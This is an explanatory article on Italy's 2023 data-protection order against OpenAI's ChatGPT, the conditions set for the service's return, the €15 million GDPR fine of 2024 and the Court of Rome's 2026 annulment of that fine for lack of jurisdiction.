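# Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT, the fine that followed and its annulment

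## How Italy blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and let it return in April

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, responded by closing it to users in Italy. The company changed its privacy notices and sign-up pages over the following weeks and reopened ChatGPT on 28 April. The Garante kept investigating and announced in December 2024 that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome annulled that decision in March 2026 because the Garante had lacked jurisdiction.

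The first order was legally a temporary limit on data processing, though it became known as a ban on ChatGPT.

### The law behind the order

The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. The regulation protects personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified from it, such as an e-mail address or a sentence on a website about a named dentist. Processing covers almost any handling of such data, from collection to display. A chatbot's answer about a real person may therefore fall under the regulation too, as Fortune (2023) pointed out when the Garante issued its order.

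Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Here that was OpenAI. It held data on users, who had signed up and typed things into ChatGPT, and on people who had done nothing except appear in the text on which OpenAI trained its models. This second group is enormous. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later fining decision (Decision 755), reports this exchange and gives the fullest account of what OpenAI did in 2023.

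Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. It must choose one before it starts and tell people which. Contract covers whatever a company must do to deliver what the customer signed up for. OpenAI has to read a question to answer it, but it is much harder to argue that it must also train its models on the question, and a contract cannot cover people who never signed one. Legitimate interest allows a controller to process data for its own purpose if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. It requires no permission in advance, which makes it attractive for training on data about millions of strangers, but people have a right to object.

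An authority such as the Garante can demand information, order a controller to change its practices, restrict or forbid processing, and impose fines. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Italy, defying an order can also be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU answers for its cross-border processing mainly to a lead authority, the national regulator in the country of its main establishment. The Garante held that OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so the rule did not apply and each national authority could act independently on its own territory. OpenAI was setting up an Irish subsidiary that month, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became its lead authority on 15 February 2024.

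### The bug of 20 March

On Monday 20 March 2023, some people who opened ChatGPT saw titles from a stranger's chat history. Some may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation if both users were active at about the same time. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the fault the same day and published a technical explanation later that week.

According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a cache, a fast temporary store. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, each with one queue for requests and another for answers. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection received it. Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data and produced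 an error. Occasionally it was the expected type, and one user received another's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, a change OpenAI made to its server accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests.

The more serious leak concerned payments. Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time (9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Italy), the bug may have exposed details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active then. Another user could have seen their name, e-mail address, payment address, card type, the last four digits of the card and its expiry date, but not the full card number. The 1.2% is an upper limit, because data leaked only if someone opened a confirmation e-mail sent to the wrong person or clicked through to the subscription page at the wrong moment. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data reached a stranger was "extremely low". It wrote to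 everyone who might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy, but reported the breach to the Irish authority and not to the Garante.

The Garante did not base the block on the 440 people affected by the bug. Its order of 30 March does not mention the bug and refers only to numerous media reports about how ChatGPT works. The next day's press release, reproduced in CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, does mention it. The legal scholar Pier Giorgio Chiara (2025) traces the investigation to press reports of the breach, as does the Garante in Decision 755. So the bug prompted the investigation, but the Garante then objected to the ordinary running of the service.

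### Order 112

The order has the number 112 in the Garante's register. In it the Garante (2023) made four findings.

- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting and processing personal data to train its algorithms.
- What ChatGPT said about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
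- OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but nothing checked anyone's age, and younger children could get answers wholly unsuitable for them.

The Garante concluded that OpenAI was in breach of five articles of the GDPR. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists them as Articles 5 (general principles, including accuracy), 6 (legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 13 (information) and 25 (data protection by design).

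The first finding was too strong as regards users, because OpenAI did have a privacy policy, which it had updated on 14 March. In Decision 755 the Garante made the more careful complaint that this version existed only in English, that people could not easily read it before entering their details, and that it did not make clear that their chats were used for training. The policy contained nothing about non-users.

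The finding on legal basis had the widest consequences. A company can rewrite a notice in a week, but if it had no legal basis for training, the training it had already done was unlawful. The accuracy rule was hard to apply for a different reason. Somebody can look up a wrong entry in a credit file and correct it, but a language model composes each answer by predicting the next piece of text and has no such entry to correct.

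Based on these findings, the Garante imposed a provisional limitation, which temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of all personal data of people in Italy during the investigation. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order. OpenAI had twenty days to report what it had done and offer any justification, which Fortune mistakenly reported as the deadline to comply.

OpenAI itself closed access to ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante had not ordered it to take the service offline, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the practical result for users in Italy was the same. In a notice quoted by the Lokmat Times, OpenAI told them with regret that it had switched ChatGPT off at the Garante's request, and it refunded everyone in Italy who had bought a Plus subscription in March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the withdrawal on Twitter and said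 OpenAI thought it was following all privacy laws, according to WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023).

Closing the service in Italy did not address everything in the order. The training data still included information about people in Italy who had never used ChatGPT, and a user in France could still ask about them. Fortune noted on 31 March that it was unclear whether the Garante wanted ChatGPT to stop returning any information about Italians, and Order 112 does not clarify this.

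The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order against ChatGPT alone on Thursday 30 March, under a rule for urgent cases. The Garante announced it on Friday 31 March, and OpenAI shut off access the same day. Such an order lapses unless the full panel ratifies it at its next meeting, within thirty days. The panel ratified this one on 8 April. ChatGPT came back on Friday 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI shut off access.

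### Nine conditions for a return

On 3 April, OpenAI e-mailed the Garante to offer a meeting, and its senior managers spoke to the panel by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, OpenAI promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the block. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), Order 114, instead set nine conditions and suspended the block from the day OpenAI met the first seven, with no further decision needed. The investigation continued, and the Garante kept the right to step in again if OpenAI carried out the measures badly.

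OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 28 April that it had met conditions 1 to 7, and reopened ChatGPT that day, two days before the deadline. The table lists the conditions alongside OpenAI's replies, as the Garante later recorded them in Decision 755.

| | What the Garante ordered | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice telling users and non-users how and why OpenAI processes their data for training, and what rights they have | 30 April | It had published a policy on training in its privacy policy and help centre |
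| 2 | Give people in Italy, users or not, a tool to object to the use of data about them that OpenAI obtained from third parties | 30 April | A form for people in Europe to object or ask for erasure, plus an e-mail address |
| 3 | Give them a tool to request and obtain correction of false personal data in ChatGPT's output, or erasure if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | It was still researching correction; people could use the same form or address |
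| 4 | Link to the user notice where people can read it before registering, and show it to existing users on their return | 30 April | Links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and a window with links for existing users |
| 5 | Drop contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | It chose legitimate interest |
| 6 | If the choice is legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object to training on their own data | 30 April | An opt-out form, reachable from the terms of service, privacy policy and FAQ |
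| 7 | Put all users in Italy through an age gate that keeps out anyone declaring an age under 18 | 30 April | New users enter a date of birth; those aged 13 to 17 confirm parental consent; existing users confirm that they are over 13 and, if under 18, have consent |
| 8 | Submit a plan for age verification that keeps out under-13s, and under-18s without parental consent | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September | A list of options on 31 May, a chosen supplier on 29 September |
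| 9 | Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Newspaper notices and an interview, to which the Garante objected because it had not agreed them |

Conditions 2 and 6 concerned people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI went further and opened its forms to all of Europe. For users, condition 6 mostly made an existing way to opt out of training easier to find. OpenAI later told the Garante that users had been able to opt out by contacting support since ChatGPT's launch, and through an online form since February 2023.

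Condition 5 changed the legal basis for training on users' chats. OpenAI's letter of 6 April had referred to both legitimate interest and contract, in a way that the Garante later called confused. From 28 April OpenAI relied on contract for running the service and on legitimate interest for training, which gave users the right to object. The order let OpenAI judge which of the two permitted bases was appropriate, but in *ChatGPT* (2023), the press release announcing the conditions, the Garante reserved the power to check that choice later. The condition did not cover training that OpenAI had already done. *At the speed of AI* (2023), published by the law firm Lewis Silkin in May, said it was still unclear whether OpenAI had collected its historical training data on a valid basis, or whether it would delete any of that data on request. The firm's lawyers found that the link to the objection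 form worked, but left open whether anything happened inside the system afterwards.

Correcting false statements was the hardest demand to meet. According to the Garante's press release, which Paganini (2023) reproduced in *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands*, OpenAI's position on 28 April was that correcting inaccuracies was technically impossible for the time being, but that people could have the information erased. This was close to what the Garante had asked for, since condition 3 accepted erasure where correction was impossible. But the condition required that people be able to "obtain" correction or erasure, and OpenAI had supplied only a way to request it. The result of a successful request became clearer only in November 2023, when OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for instance by further training, and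 otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's output. Blocking output helps someone about whom ChatGPT keeps producing a false story, but it falls short of erasure in the usual sense because it need not remove anything from the model or its training data.

OpenAI's age gate did not follow the wording of the order. Condition 7 required a gate that excluded minors, and the Garante had explained in its press release that new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI's gate also let in minors of 13 or over who confirmed that they had a parent's consent. Existing users only had to press one button on the welcome-back page. OpenAI had in effect applied the looser standard of condition 8, which allows teenagers in with parental consent, but without the checks that condition 8 was meant to bring. The Garante accepted this and listed the button among the improvements in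 its release of 28 April, whose tone Lewis Silkin found "much more conciliatory" than a month before. Nobody checked the answers, so a child of eleven could get in by typing a different year of birth. This was not OpenAI's failing at this stage, because the order required only a declared age for April.

OpenAI conceded little. On the day of the return, Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) quoted its spokesperson as saying that the company had "addressed or clarified" the issues the Garante raised. The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) described Italy as the first Western country to have temporarily banned the service and said OpenAI had met "the majority" of the measures. "The majority" was accurate, since conditions 8 and 9 were still outstanding.

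### From a declared age to a checked one

Condition 8 gave OpenAI until 31 May to propose a form of age verification, which tries to establish how old people are rather than just asking them, as an age gate does. In its letter of that date, OpenAI listed options without choosing one: an outside company, Italy's public digital identity system (SPID), artificial intelligence, a credit card check combined with something else, or questions designed to confirm a parent's consent. OpenAI also said that Europe had no common position on age verification. The Garante replied on 22 June that it was up to OpenAI to choose a method, and that it had to do so by September.

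On 29 September, one day before the deadline, OpenAI named Yoti, an age-verification company. Yoti does the check and sends OpenAI only a session number and the result. OpenAI initially proposed three methods. Users could register an identity document and a photograph once in Yoti's app, then scan a QR code to enter ChatGPT. They could take a selfie from which software estimated their age. Or they could scan an identity document and take a selfie, and Yoti would compare the two.

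After a short trial OpenAI changed the list. The version that it described to the Garante on 20 November, for users in Italy only, dropped the app registration and added a payment card:

- **Selfie estimate.** Yoti estimates the user's age from a photograph and deletes the photograph immediately.
- **Identity document.** The user scans a passport, driving licence or identity card, and Yoti works out the age from the date of birth. It deletes the data when the session ends, or after 25 hours if the user never finishes.
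- **Credit card.** Yoti requests authorisation for a temporary charge of £0.30 on a card in the user's own name.

These checks are much harder to fool than a date-of-birth box, but some meet condition 8 better than others. OpenAI gave the selfie estimate's average error as 1.79 years, which is precise enough to tell a ten-year-old from an adult. But the Garante cared most about separating children under 13 from older users, and an error of that size can easily put a twelve- or thirteen-year-old in the wrong group. Condition 8 also required a parent's consent for everyone under 18, and none of the three methods, as the Garante describes them in Decision 755, establishes whether a parent has agreed.

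## The €15 million fine of 2024

On 4 April 2023, a few days after the block, the Garante sent OpenAI a first set of questions about how ChatGPT worked, and OpenAI replied on 19 May. OpenAI answered a second set on 20 November, in the same letter that described the Yoti checks. On 26 January 2024 the Garante brought formal charges, most of them about the service as it stood on 30 March 2023. OpenAI filed its defence on 11 March and argued its case at the Garante's offices in Rome on 11 April. The Garante adopted Decision 755 on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December.

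The gap between those last two dates has misled some readers. On 17 December the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree common positions, adopted an opinion on AI models. The Garante (2024) mentioned the opinion in its press release, and Lewis Silkin concluded that the Garante had cited it in reaching the decision. It cannot have done so, because the decision came more than six weeks before the opinion.

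Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, while the case was under way. The Garante therefore claimed jurisdiction only over infringements that had ended before the change, and found five. It sent continuing ones to Ireland, which left the Irish regulator with two larger questions: whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data, and whether ChatGPT's output about people is accurate enough.

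### What OpenAI disclosed about its training data

OpenAI told the Garante that it trained its models on public web pages, data licensed from other companies, and text from users and hired trainers. For pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, Common Crawl was the main source for both GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, and GPT-4, which was behind the paid version. OpenAI also ran its own web crawler, GPTBot, which website owners could block by naming it in a settings file. OpenAI considered anything freely and openly available on the internet to be public, which excluded pages that require an account, such as much of social media.

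The Garante recorded many safeguards. OpenAI avoided the dark web and sites that hold large amounts of personal data, and it filtered out spam, hate speech and adult content. Before using people's chats for fine-tuning, a later stage that adjusts how a trained model behaves, it separated them from users' accounts, ran a filter to remove identifying details and had human reviewers check the result. The Garante also listed "deduplication", which it described as a process by which the model learns only from information that appears several times on the web. The word normally means removing repeated copies, so the explanation may be garbled.

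OpenAI said that it could not exclude all personal information from training, because a model needs such information to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. At the hearing it added that the finished model was not a database, and that data should count as dematerialised once it had been broken into tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. If that were right, a model would contain little that anyone could correct or erase. The Garante did not address this argument in its findings.

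### A breach reported only to Ireland

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must report a data breach to the competent authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI reported the March bug to the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, within the limit, and gave the number of affected users by country, but it sent nothing to the Garante.

OpenAI explained that it had been about to open an Irish subsidiary, which was created a few days after the bug, and that it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would pass the report on. The Garante replied that OpenAI could not rely on an establishment that did not yet exist. Without one, it had to notify the authority of every EU country where the breach had affected people.

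The Garante rated this infringement as low in seriousness. The bug may have affected only 440 people in Italy, and OpenAI had fixed it quickly and reported it, though to the wrong regulator, Ireland's. The Garante's press release doesn't mention that report, so the lapse looks worse there than in the decision.

### No legal basis on record at launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Garante held that by then the company should have chosen a legal basis for training and been able to prove it, since Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate their compliance. OpenAI produced an impact assessment, which examines the risks of processing to people, and a legitimate interest assessment. The first draft of the impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The legitimate interest assessment had no date, but OpenAI later said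 that it had finished the first draft on the same day.

OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. It said the GDPR did not apply before the launch, when it offered nothing to people in the EU, and began to apply only once people there had discovered ChatGPT and started to use it as a service. Its lawyers began work on the assessment on 11 January 2023, and on 14 March it added a mention of its legitimate interests in developing its services to the privacy policy.

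The Garante agreed that the GDPR applied only from the launch, but rejected a later start because whether a company offers a service in the EU depends on what the company does and intends, and OpenAI had made a free, easy-to-use website available worldwide. Everything OpenAI had produced was therefore too late. The Garante also found the wording of 14 March too vague to tell people what the legal basis for training was.

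At the hearing, OpenAI said that the privacy notice in force at launch had already named legitimate interest as the legal basis for improving the service. The Garante did not answer this point in its findings, and it had examined only the 14 March 2023 version of the notice. The earlier notice might not have covered training clearly enough, but it would have shown that OpenAI had considered a legal basis in time.

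Press coverage made this finding sound broader than it was. AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* (2024) reported that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante wrote "without first identifying" one in its English press release. A company can fail to document a basis that would have been valid. The Garante expressly declined to say whether legitimate interest was valid, for users or anyone else. OpenAI was still relying on it, so any infringement would be continuing and a matter for Ireland. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) says the Garante "merely demonstrated" that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a basis before it started.

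Chiara regards legitimate interest as the most workable basis for training a language model. In its 2026 guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, the EDPB says that controllers can rely on legitimate interest if they meet the usual conditions. It adds that safeguards, such as not collecting certain categories of data, can help tip the balance in the controller's favour. On that view, OpenAI's choice of legitimate interest was at least possible, but the Garante never assessed whether the company's safeguards were good enough.

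The decision also barely addresses the original web scraping. OpenAI said it had collected its pre-training data before ChatGPT was available in the EU, and the Garante considered only the period from the launch onward.

### A privacy policy silent on training

OpenAI rejected the Garante's complaints about its privacy policy of 14 March 2023, saying it had told users enough about training. The policy listed improving services and conducting research among the purposes for using personal data, and since ChatGPT's launch a pop-up had warned users that AI trainers might review their conversations to improve OpenAI's systems. For people who didn't use ChatGPT, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and notices published since 2016, including those describing how it trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on public web data.

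The Garante rejected this defence. It reasoned that online companies routinely say they use data to improve their services, and a reader would not guess that this meant training a generative model. Pop-ups and help pages can add to a privacy notice but cannot replace it, and people who had never used ChatGPT had no reason to look for the research papers. The Garante also found that the defence conflicted with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's success had surprised it, because if OpenAI had been a specialised laboratory working in a narrow field, the average person was even less likely to have read its technical reports.

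That answer is convincing, but the choice of legal provision is less convincing. The Garante relied on Article 13, which fits users because it covers data that a controller collects from the person concerned. OpenAI had taken data about non-users from the web, and the GDPR covers data obtained from elsewhere in Article 14, which the Garante did not include in its charges. But it also found a breach of the general principle of transparency in Article 5, which protects both groups. It reasoned that people did not know about the training and could not reasonably have expected it.

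### No age checks

OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required users under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian, but OpenAI did not check age or permission until the block. It argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, that it filtered harmful material out of answers for users of every age, and that it had complied with the Garante's age conditions voluntarily. It also objected to the charge under Article 8, on children's consent, because that article applies only where consent is the legal basis, and OpenAI relied on contract to run ChatGPT.

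The Garante accepted the objection and dropped the charge, although Chiara lists Article 8 among the infringements. But a controller that relies on contract, as OpenAI did, must be able to show that the contract is valid. Under OpenAI's own terms, a fifteen-year-old needed a parent's permission, and because OpenAI checked nothing, it could not show that any teenager had it. The Garante found a breach of Articles 24 and 25, which require suitable technical and organisational measures and data protection by design. It acknowledged that Europe had no agreed standard for verifying age, but did not regard this as a reason to do nothing.

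The finding covers only the period before the block. As Chiara notes, the Garante did not assess the Yoti checks, so the decision does not establish whether they were good enough.

### The campaign of May 2023

On 15 May 2023, the deadline for the information campaign that Order 114 required, OpenAI reported what it had done. *La Repubblica* had published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, which covered how people could keep their data out of training. The company had also bought space in that day's print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* and put up a page on its website. It was preparing an educational video that it hoped to release with the Garante.

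The Garante had not agreed to any of this, and three days later it objected strongly and asked for a new plan. OpenAI offered on 23 May to arrange messages on national television and radio. On 22 June the Garante replied that the plans for newspapers and television fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended audience. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

At the hearing OpenAI called the episode a misunderstanding. It said that in early 2023 it had employed fewer than 400 people, had no marketing department, and had had about five weeks to organise a national campaign. It had gone ahead without an agreed text because Order 114 set out the main points of the message, and it was willing to run another campaign. The Garante held that OpenAI had disobeyed an order, because it had not agreed the content and the campaign was too short and used too few media. This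 mattered most for non-users, who would not see a pop-up in ChatGPT about the right to object and whom OpenAI had no other means of informing.

### Accuracy and the EDPB task force

The Garante had also charged OpenAI with breaching the principle of accuracy, because ChatGPT produced false statements about people. OpenAI answered that it had warned users about errors since the launch, and that no language model could be made completely accurate. It cited a November 2023 study that found fewer hallucinations, or invented statements, in OpenAI's models than in its main competitors'.

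A European task force had already considered the problem. The EDPB set it up on 13 April 2023, two days after Order 114, with every EU data protection authority taking part, according to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB* (2024). In its report of 24 May 2024, as the Garante summarises it, the task force accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide correct facts, but said that users are likely to take the answers as correct. It said OpenAI should therefore explain that ChatGPT generates text by probability, that its reliability is limited, and that a fluent answer may still be biased or distorted. The task force thought such warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

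That headline overstates the passage beneath it. The task force was saying that a controller cannot meet the accuracy principle with disclaimers alone. The passage does not settle the much harder question of how accurate a chatbot must be. No language model could comply if the law required every statement about every person to be true, and the passage does not say what lower standard would be enough.

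The Garante called the accuracy issue far from resolved. OpenAI was still working on it in February 2024, so the Garante treated any infringement as continuing and sent the file to Ireland.

### How the Garante reached €15 million

Under Article 83(3) of the GDPR, when a controller commits several infringements through the same or linked processing, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious one. The Garante applied this rule to the failings on legal basis, transparency and age checks, and treated transparency as the most serious. It counted the unreported breach and the disobeyed order separately.

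OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023 was $1,029,186,389, or about €948 million. The maximum fine for the grouped infringements was 4% of this, about €37.9 million. The maximum for disobeying the order was the same. The maximum for failing to report a breach was the higher of €10 million and 2% of turnover, which was about €19 million.

| Infringement | Completed, according to the Garante | Seriousness | Legal maximum | Fine |
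|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age checks | 30 November 2022 | High | €37.9 million | €9,000,000 |
| Breach not reported to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | Low | €19.0 million | €320,000 |
| Information campaign not agreed | 15 May 2023 | High | €37.9 million | €5,680,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **€15,000,000** |

The total fine is 1.58% of turnover. The three maximum fines add up to about €95 million, so the Garante imposed far less than the law allowed.

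The Garante rated the grouped infringements as highly serious mainly because of the number of people involved. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data potentially included anyone in the country with public information online. The technology was new and spreading fast, and the data probably included sensitive information and information about children. The Garante gave OpenAI no credit for the short duration, from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023, because only the block had ended the infringements. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the dates in the table, because the Garante had claimed jurisdiction by treating the same infringements as complete on the day of the launch.

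An authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. OpenAI argued that any infringement was neither, since it had never planned to run a major consumer service and had quickly improved its practices once it was running one. The Garante took this argument as evidence of negligence, which it called serious, because a company must comply before it starts processing data rather than after its product succeeds.

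The Garante then weighed two aggravating factors. It found that OpenAI bore a high degree of responsibility because it had launched ChatGPT without adequate safeguards, and that the infringements had benefited the company financially by giving it a competitive advantage. OpenAI had denied gaining anything from them, and the Garante put no figure on the benefit. The Garante counted the new privacy notices, the age gate and the measures to limit personal data in training as mitigating factors. In its press release, it described this as taking account of the company's "cooperative attitude".

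It is impossible to tell how these factors produced the figure of €9 million. The Garante refers to EDPB guidelines under which an authority sets a starting amount and then adjusts it, but it published neither the starting amounts nor the adjustments.

The most surprising figure is the €5.68 million for the campaign, more than a third of the total. The Garante considered this violation serious because, it said, ChatGPT's return had depended on the order. Yet Order 114 allowed OpenAI to reopen ChatGPT once it had met the first seven conditions, and the campaign was not due until more than two weeks after the service came back. The final order to pay also mistakenly cites Article 32, on data security, which the Garante had not found OpenAI to have breached, and omits Article 33, on reporting breaches, which it had.

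### A second campaign and OpenAI's reply

As a further sanction, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run the kind of campaign it had wanted in 2023, this time for six months. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan and had to start the campaign within 45 days of hearing that the Garante had approved it. The campaign was to explain how ChatGPT collects data about users and non-users for training, and how people can object or have their data erased. The Garante ordered it under Article 166(7) of Italy's Privacy Code, a power it had not used before.

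Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the penalty as the first for generative AI under the GDPR. According to AP, OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. This implies Italian revenue of a little over €750,000. The Garante blacked out the Italian figures in its published decision, so the amount cannot be checked there, but it is plausible for a paid service that OpenAI had launched only in February 2023.

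Italian law allowed OpenAI to close the case by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within 60 days. OpenAI appealed instead, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

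## Why a Rome court annulled the fine in 2026

OpenAI asked the Court of Rome to annul the fine and the campaign order or, failing that, to reduce the fine. On 21 March 2025 the court declared that the appeal had automatically suspended the campaign while the case was pending. It also suspended the fine for that period, on condition that OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full €15 million from a leading bank or insurer within 60 days. OpenAI filed the guarantee on 22 May.

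Judge Damiana Colla, sitting alone, heard the parties on 18 March 2026 and annulled Decision 755 the same day in judgment 4153/2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Her full reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal. Two concerned the Garante's jurisdiction, and the rest covered the date from which the GDPR applied, the five infringements, the size of the fine and the campaign. The judge accepted the first ground, that the case belonged to Ireland, and so did not rule on the other nine. The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law and whether €15 million was too much. Each side had to pay its own legal costs, partly because the questions were new.

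WSGR, an American law firm that represented OpenAI, announced that the court had set aside both the fine and the campaign order. The two orders of 2023 still stand, since OpenAI had not challenged the block or the nine conditions in this case. The judge also accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened formal proceedings as late as January 2024. The annulment did cover the €5.68 million penalty for disobeying Order 114, because the Garante had imposed it in Decision 755.

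### Two theories of jurisdiction

Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each national authority acts on its own territory. The one-stop-shop rule in Article 56 is an exception. The regulation has no rule for a company that acquires its first EU establishment during a case, as OpenAI did.

In Decision 755, the Garante argued that jurisdiction over continuing infringements moved to Ireland on 15 February 2024, while Italy kept jurisdiction over those already complete. Under this theory, a company that had committed several separate infringements might have to answer to more than one authority.

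In court, both sides relied on the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs that act. The Garante applied it to the infringement, which OpenAI had committed when it had no EU establishment, while OpenAI applied it to the decision of 2 November 2024, which the Garante had adopted when Ireland was already in charge. The court ruled in OpenAI's favour, but on a different ground. It held that a pending case moves as a whole to the new authority unless the first one has already made a final decision.

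The table applies the two theories to the dates in the case.

| Date | Event | Garante's theory | Court's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT; the Garante treats the infringements on legal basis, transparency and age checks as complete | Italy gains jurisdiction over all three and keeps it | Italy may act for now |
| 23 March 2023 | The time limit for reporting the data breach runs out | Italy gains and keeps jurisdiction | Italy may act for now |
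| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI creates its Irish subsidiary | No change | No change |
| 15 May 2023 | The deadline for the information campaign passes | Italy gains and keeps jurisdiction | Italy may act for now |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante brings charges | Italy may proceed | Italy may proceed |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment | Ireland takes over continuing infringements only | Ireland takes over the whole case |
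| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts Decision 755 | Valid for all five infringements | Invalid for all five |

The Irish subsidiary existed for almost eleven months before it affected jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, an establishment requires real and lasting activity, so registering a company is not enough. OpenAI told the Garante that the subsidiary began providing ChatGPT to users in Europe and acting as a controller on 15 February 2024.

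Under the court's reasoning, this objection would not have applied to a fine adopted on 14 February. But the Garante could not realistically have met that date, because it had brought its charges only 20 days before the handover and still had to hear OpenAI's defence. To keep the case, it would have had to bring charges much earlier.

### How the court reached its conclusion

The court relied mainly on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). The French and Swedish authorities had asked whether an authority's jurisdiction becomes fixed when it receives a complaint, opens an investigation, starts formal proceedings or makes its decision. The EDPB answered that jurisdiction becomes fixed only at the final decision. If a company sets up its first EU establishment before then, "every pending proceeding" goes to the authority in that establishment's country.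 Steps the first authority has already taken remain valid, and the new authority can use the first one's evidence.

The court treated the Opinion as an authoritative guide, though it is not binding law, because its purpose is to make authorities across Europe apply the GDPR consistently.

The Garante's best argument came from paragraph 16, where the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". It read the sentence to mean that a company is more likely to move during a long infringement, but may also move after an infringement has ended and before the authority has decided.

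The court was right about the word, and the EDPB's conclusions contain no exception for completed infringements. But the rest of paragraph 16 is less helpful to OpenAI. The EDPB explained that a change of establishment can matter only if the company committed the infringements over a period of time. This sounds more like a condition than a remark about probability.

The EDPB's ChatGPT task force used similar language in its 2024 report. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points to a footnote saying that pending proceedings over continuing infringements should move to the lead authority. The footnote fits the Garante's theory but does not settle what happens to completed infringements. The court did not discuss it.

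The court also had a practical reason to prefer the date of the final decision. That date is easy to establish, while whether an infringement is complete or continuing is often open to argument. The EDPB had chosen the date partly to reduce the risk that two authorities would claim the same case, or that none would.

The court next reasoned that a judge must decide jurisdiction before the merits, and that the duration of an infringement is part of the merits. On the Garante's theory, a judge would have to examine each infringement in detail before knowing whether the authority could rule on it. The court also objected that one case could be divided between several authorities, as had happened when the Garante kept five infringements and sent other matters to Ireland. These are good reasons to want a simple rule, but a judge sometimes has to examine facts to decide jurisdiction. The EDPB's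 own approach, for example, requires someone to check that a new establishment is genuine.

The court then rejected the Garante's argument about the law in force at the time of the infringements. The Garante had cited Article 11 of the preliminary provisions to Italy's Civil Code, under which new laws do not apply to the past. But the law had not changed, since the GDPR applied throughout. The change was factual, in that OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU, and the EDPB had already explained the consequences of such a change.

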